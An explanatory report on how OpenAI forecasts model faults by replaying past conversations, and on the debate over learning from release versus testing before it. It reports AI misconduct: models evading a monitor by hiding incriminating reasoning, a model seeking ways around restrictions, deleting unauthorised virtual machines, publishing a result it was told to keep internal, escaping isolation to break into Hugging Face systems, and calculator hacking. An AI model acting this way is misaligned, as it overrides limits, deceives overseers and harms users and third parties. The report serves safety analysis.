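Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in this replay and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had written about being tested, Astra still had 57% fewer flags. This suggests that awareness of being tested doesn't explain the whole improvement, but the check can't exclude tasks in which a model recognised the test and didn't mention it. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, which the monitor uses to judge misbehaviour. Some of the fall in flags may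 therefore reflect misbehaviour that was harder for the monitor to detect.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

If OpenAI let an unreleased coding agent use real tools in a replay, the agent could delete files or send data to other computers, causing the kind of damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate what each tool would have returned. This simulator has access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, and a database of past tool results. It can also read from some network services but can't change anything on them.

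To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information, and 49.5% when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In later replays with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the judge chose the simulated one 42% and 43% of the time, so it did better than guessing.

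OpenAI got a useful warning about GPT-5.6 Sol from this method. In the replay, Sol took seriously harmful actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its employees used the model. In one real case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it ran the deletion on three others, and unsaved work may have been lost. OpenAI judged such behaviour rare in absolute terms, released the model, and advised users to supervise it on long tasks.

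### Faults that a replay can miss

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Even a fault that occurs that often has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200,000 replies. At the hypothetical billion replies a day, users would encounter it 5,000 times daily. OpenAI can replay more conversations, which, unlike a live test of the same size, exposes nobody to the new model. But for catastrophic faults that might occur once in ten million conversations, Williams and colleagues recommend other methods, such as red-teaming.

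Users may also change their behavior. A model that is better at medical questions will attract more of them, and a new tool will prompt requests that nobody made before. For GPT-5.4, such changes caused less error than the simulation's software did, but its users already knew ChatGPT well. Even without a new model, the rates of many faults shifted considerably from week to week, partly because OpenAI adjusted its system prompts. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

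Each replay tests only one reply, a limitation that matters most for harms that develop slowly. Suppose a user suspects that a neighbour is spying on them, and the old model has spent ten messages gently questioning the idea. The new model replies only to the eleventh message, when the user has already received the old model's good advice. If the new model had handled the whole conversation, it might have agreed with the user at the second message, and the user might have written something much more alarming by the eleventh. Preliminary experiments with several replies in a row didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but a simulated user may not become more deluded the way a real one would. OpenAI separately tests long conversations about mental health, using simulated users who are deliberately difficult.

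The method is also limited by what the grader can detect. The same grader measures the forecast and the outcome, so if it misses a kind of flattery in both, the forecast will still look accurate. Sycophancy, which led OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update in April 2025, isn't one of the 20 faults, although the category for reinforcing delusions covers some of its worst forms. OpenAI could add a grader for sycophancy and reuse the same conversations.

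### Whose conversations OpenAI replays

The study used only conversations from people whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which people may choose for their most private questions. The forecasts may therefore be least reliable for some of the most sensitive uses.

Replaying a conversation avoids the main objection to hidden experiments, because nobody gets a manipulated or untested product. But it still uses people's words for a purpose they may not have had in mind when they accepted a setting. Removing names helps, but someone who describes their illness, job and village may still be recognisable. Conversations also contain details about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to their use. OpenAI publishes only aggregate results, so the remaining risk lies mostly in how it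 stores and handles the text.

Outside researchers can't check these forecasts because they don't have the conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a substitute, WildChat, which is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. In return for free access to ChatGPT models, its users explicitly agreed to have their chats published, which is much clearer consent than a setting.

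With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error for the three models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's recent data. (The 1.5 given earlier is a median, which large errors affect less.) Replaying WildChat conversations also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to that in real use. The method did far worse on faults involving tools and long tasks, which is unsurprising because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

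Outsiders face other obstacles. They usually can't see a model's full reasoning, and without it the average forecast error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance. They would also need access to a model before its release to warn anyone in time. Only OpenAI could check the accuracy of the WildChat forecasts, because doing so required its private data. WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, so the errors might be larger for another company's chatbot. Williams and colleagues ask other companies to measure this on their own data.

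A company can't use past conversations to foresee what people will ask of a new kind of feature, because there are none to replay. Meta couldn't have used the method for Muse Image's tagging feature, for example, because nobody had been able to tag a stranger's account before. For a new kind of product, a company would first need some people to use an early version, perhaps volunteers in a small trial who had agreed to let it replay their requests on later versions.

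## Whether testing on users can replace evaluation before release

Replaying old conversations can't fully predict how people will use a new model. OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, arguing that a company learns a great deal about safety by releasing models step by step. Critics say this leaves the public to do the testing. Which side is right depends on the harm. Users will complain about an irritating personality within hours, but a company should test whether its model can help someone make a weapon before releasing it.

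### The case for learning from release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (early 2025) bases the policy of gradual release on a view of how AI progresses. OpenAI once expected a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. Before such a jump, a company could practise only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, so experience with the current one helps to make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

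Tests before release leave a lot to learn. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they behave in use. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are supposed to, and no set of tests can cover every possible failure. In one study the report cites, which covered more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

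Another of their examples is less favourable to OpenAI's argument. Researchers retrained language models to sound warmer, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, though their benchmark scores stayed similar. The researchers found these errors by experiment, without giving the models to customers, and a company could do the same. Bengio and colleagues take the result to imply that some harms appear only after release, but better tests before release may find faults that the usual tests miss.

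### What OpenAI learned from its own staff

Some of the best evidence for iterative deployment comes from a model that OpenAI was using only internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, the model sometimes looked for ways around restrictions that kept it from finishing a task, where earlier models had usually stopped. Each step could look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

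OpenAI paused access because its existing evaluations had missed this behaviour. It built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

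This is good evidence that a company can't rely on evaluation alone. It is much weaker evidence for testing on customers, because OpenAI was watching a small group and could stop the model without disrupting anyone's life. OpenAI concluded that evaluations before release "remain essential". It didn't publish how many sessions it had monitored or how many went wrong, so outsiders can't tell how common the failures were.

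Testing inside a company can also affect people outside it. In one of OpenAI's internal evaluations, a model was told to share a result only internally but published it on a public website, and other people used the result before OpenAI could take it down. The result was harmless, but confidential data would have been just as hard to retrieve.

A more serious case in the same month involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered it.

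In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the long-running model and disclosing why. But he argued that a model that would circumvent its instructions is still misaligned after the company adds safeguards around it. Tests built from incidents have the same weakness as OpenAI's sycophancy score, because a model trained to pass them may learn to avoid only the failures they cover.

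### Who has to prove what

In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. A 2025 company statement presented this as caution from a time when OpenAI expected a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this account. Brundage said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, so the launch was itself an example of iterative deployment. He thought the statement set up a burden of proof under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger could justify a delay, and the rule was "otherwise, just keep shipping".

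Evidence of harm usually arrives later than evidence of popularity, as it did with HH. A company that requires stronger evidence for doubts about a feature than for enthusiasm will therefore keep releasing harmful features before it has evidence of the harm.

Brundage's charge fits the tone of OpenAI's statement but not all of its content. OpenAI also wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it might limit some future models to trusted users or constrained settings. Since then it has accepted more of the burden itself. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The concerns included whether the model stayed within what users had authorised and accurately reported what it had done.

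That month OpenAI also argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because nobody yet knows how to make such an argument as rigorous for AI as it is in those industries.

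Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people even debated the decision on Astra. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison works well for faults a company already knows about. Iterative deployment is a way to find unknown faults, so a company gains little by releasing a model with a serious fault it has already found.

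Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and differ only slightly. Experience with one model is then a fair guide to the next. HH shows a limit of this idea, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle but it still caused trouble. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz accepts the policy for now, but only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". A company could meet that condition by writing down, before each release, which findings would make it withdraw the model.

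### Volunteers before the public

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi compared OpenAI's policy with drug development in a 2023 opinion piece for The Hill, *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. A drug company must test a medicine on informed volunteers in several phases and show that it is safe and effective before putting it on general sale. It can't sell the medicine first and promise to fix side effects as they appear. Mizrahi wants AI companies to test their products in the same way before release. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public".

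OpenAI has a reasonable reply to part of this. A medicine stays the same for years and treats particular conditions, while people use a chatbot for almost anything and its maker may change it every few weeks. A long trial of every update would also keep people on an older version that may be worse. A six-month trial of OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5, for example, would have made people in distress wait that long for answers that OpenAI judged much better.

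Trials also miss rare harms. Even if none of 3,000 volunteers suffered a particular serious injury, the true rate could be 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. Medicine has the same problem, and Mizrahi notes that drug companies study larger populations and long-term effects after approval. So drug regulation also involves learning from a drug's release, but only after trials on volunteers have helped rule out the more common dangers.

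The comparison therefore supports trials for some AI products more than others. A company could reasonably try a new companion personality on a few thousand informed adults for several months, because people may become attached to it and rolling it back could then hurt them. Doing this for every correction to a coding assistant would be excessive.

### Four questions about a harm

A company can safely learn about a harm from its users, instead of testing for it before release, only if the harm shows up in the data the company collects, it shows up in time to act, the early cases are mild, and the company can undo them.

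| Possible harm | Visible in the company's data? | Visible in time? | Mild at first? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annoying tone | Yes | Usually within days | Yes | Yes, by a rollback |
| False medical answer | Often not | Sometimes months late | Not always | The answer, but perhaps not the injury |
| Help with a biological weapon | Only if the user doesn't hide the purpose | Perhaps not | No | No |
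| Misuse of published model weights | No, if people run them privately | Perhaps not | Not necessarily | No |

Users are better judges of an annoying tone than any prepared test, since people disagree about what annoys them. A company can try a new tone on a small group, read the complaints and restore the old one. This is safe only if the new tone does nothing worse than annoy people. Many users saw HH's flattery as a matter of style, but it could also reinforce delusions. So even a change of tone needs an evaluation of its worst likely effects before the company can decide that testing it on users is safe.

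When the risk is false medical answers, release mainly adds evidence about how people describe their symptoms, what they leave out and whether they ask a follow-up question. It is a poor way to find out whether the answers are true, because most patients can't tell. Doctors can grade answers to realistic questions, including some from past conversations, before anyone relies on them. After release, doctors should keep checking a sample of answers, since real patients will ask things the test left out. If the company finds an error, it can correct the answer within hours, but someone may already have missed an early diagnosis.

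Help with a biological weapon is the clearest case in which evidence from users comes too late. Even a cautious staged rollout would be of little use. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one user in a billion would carry out an attack with the model's help. If the company first released the model to 8 million people, the chance of an attack among them would be:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^8,000,000 ≈ 0.8%

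The rollout would therefore pass without an attack more than 99% of the time, but the chance of at least one attack after a release to 800 million people would be about 55%. The company would have learned almost nothing about this risk from the rollout, which was meant to protect everyone.

To guard against this danger, companies have to test a model's capabilities and act on the results before they know whether anyone would misuse it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a model with "High" capability in this area until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" level, it requires safeguards even during development.

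Release can still improve these safeguards. People constantly invent ways to get around a model's refusals, and a company that runs the model on its own computers can study these methods and block them. This works only if the initial safeguards are good enough that the first successful attempt is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues found that attacks on safeguards were succeeding less often than before but still at a relatively high rate.

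### Releases that no one can recall

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can halt a model on the company's research computers within 35 seconds of the decision. Nobody can build such a system for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Websites can delete their copies, which can deter casual misuse, but determined people can keep theirs, and the developer can't make them install a corrected version.

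The developer also loses sight of how people use the model. Users can run it privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards, so the developer can learn very little from an absence of complaints. Mowshowitz recalls that critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full GPT-2 model at once, before anyone knew what people would do with it. The fears about GPT-2 turned out to be exaggerated, but OpenAI could find that out gradually only while it had not yet released everything.

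Open weights have advantages. Researchers can examine the model closely, people can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and developers can adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect. More outsiders can also look for flaws. What they find may help the developer improve its next model, although it can't fix every copy of the current one.

A developer can instead do much of this learning before publishing the weights. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving auditors full access first, or releasing the model to progressively larger groups. The developer can also imitate an attacker, as OpenAI did before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It retrained versions of them for harmful purposes and reported that these did not reach its "High" threshold. This is a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses, because an attacker would remove the refusals.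 But it can't show what better retraining methods will achieve in two years, when the same weights will still be available.

Some developers argue that a new open-weight model is acceptable if it adds little to the risk from models people can already download. This comparison is sensible for a single release, but small increases accumulate. If five releases each raise the risk by 10%, the total rise is 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), although each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

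### What companies must check before release

The EU's AI Act now requires some advance evaluation of the most advanced general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. A code of practice published in 2025 sets out how developers can comply. It covers evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, information security and the reporting of serious incidents, according to Bengio and colleagues. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on Bengio and colleagues' review. California's SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose their safety frameworks and report incidents. Neither law requires official approval before a launch.

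OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets both sets of rules. The framework covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the risk is that they circumvent oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration makes the model riskier. An update like HH, which mainly changed a model's manner, might not require a revision.

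Governments can also intervene informally. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with each customer approved individually (Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). A staggered release lets a company choose who gets a powerful model first, whereas an ordinary A/B test assigns users at random.

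OpenAI's own process now has three stages, which it set out in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*: research, use by staff, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 gives the details:

- Before staff use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it respects restrictions and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. Some of these tests replay past coding sessions.
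- While staff use it, OpenAI monitors all of its activity, because the model can now reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.
- Before the public gets it, OpenAI runs further safety evaluations and automated attacks, and reviews the warnings that arose during staff use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

This order uses evidence from release well, because each group of users is larger than the last and OpenAI has to justify each expansion. But OpenAI's staff don't represent the public. Their use can reveal that a coding agent exceeds its instructions, but few of them are likely to be lonely teenagers or people who will ask ChatGPT about their liver tests and believe the answer.

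The formal rules also concentrate on catastrophic risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. This priority is defensible, because learning about these harms from users would come too late. Bengio and colleagues note that company frameworks give less emphasis to non-consensual intimate images and rarely set explicit numerical limits on risk. Each company therefore still has discretion over much of the checking for medical errors, flattery and emotional dependence.

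AI companies often make the final decision on release themselves. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra but told the Science Media Centre that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process.

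OpenAI has taken some steps in that direction. In November 2026 it announced that four outside organisations would begin independent assessments of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). A month earlier, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. To catch a case like HH, those evaluators would have to assess personality updates as well as major new models, and see the company's own testers' notes before launch.
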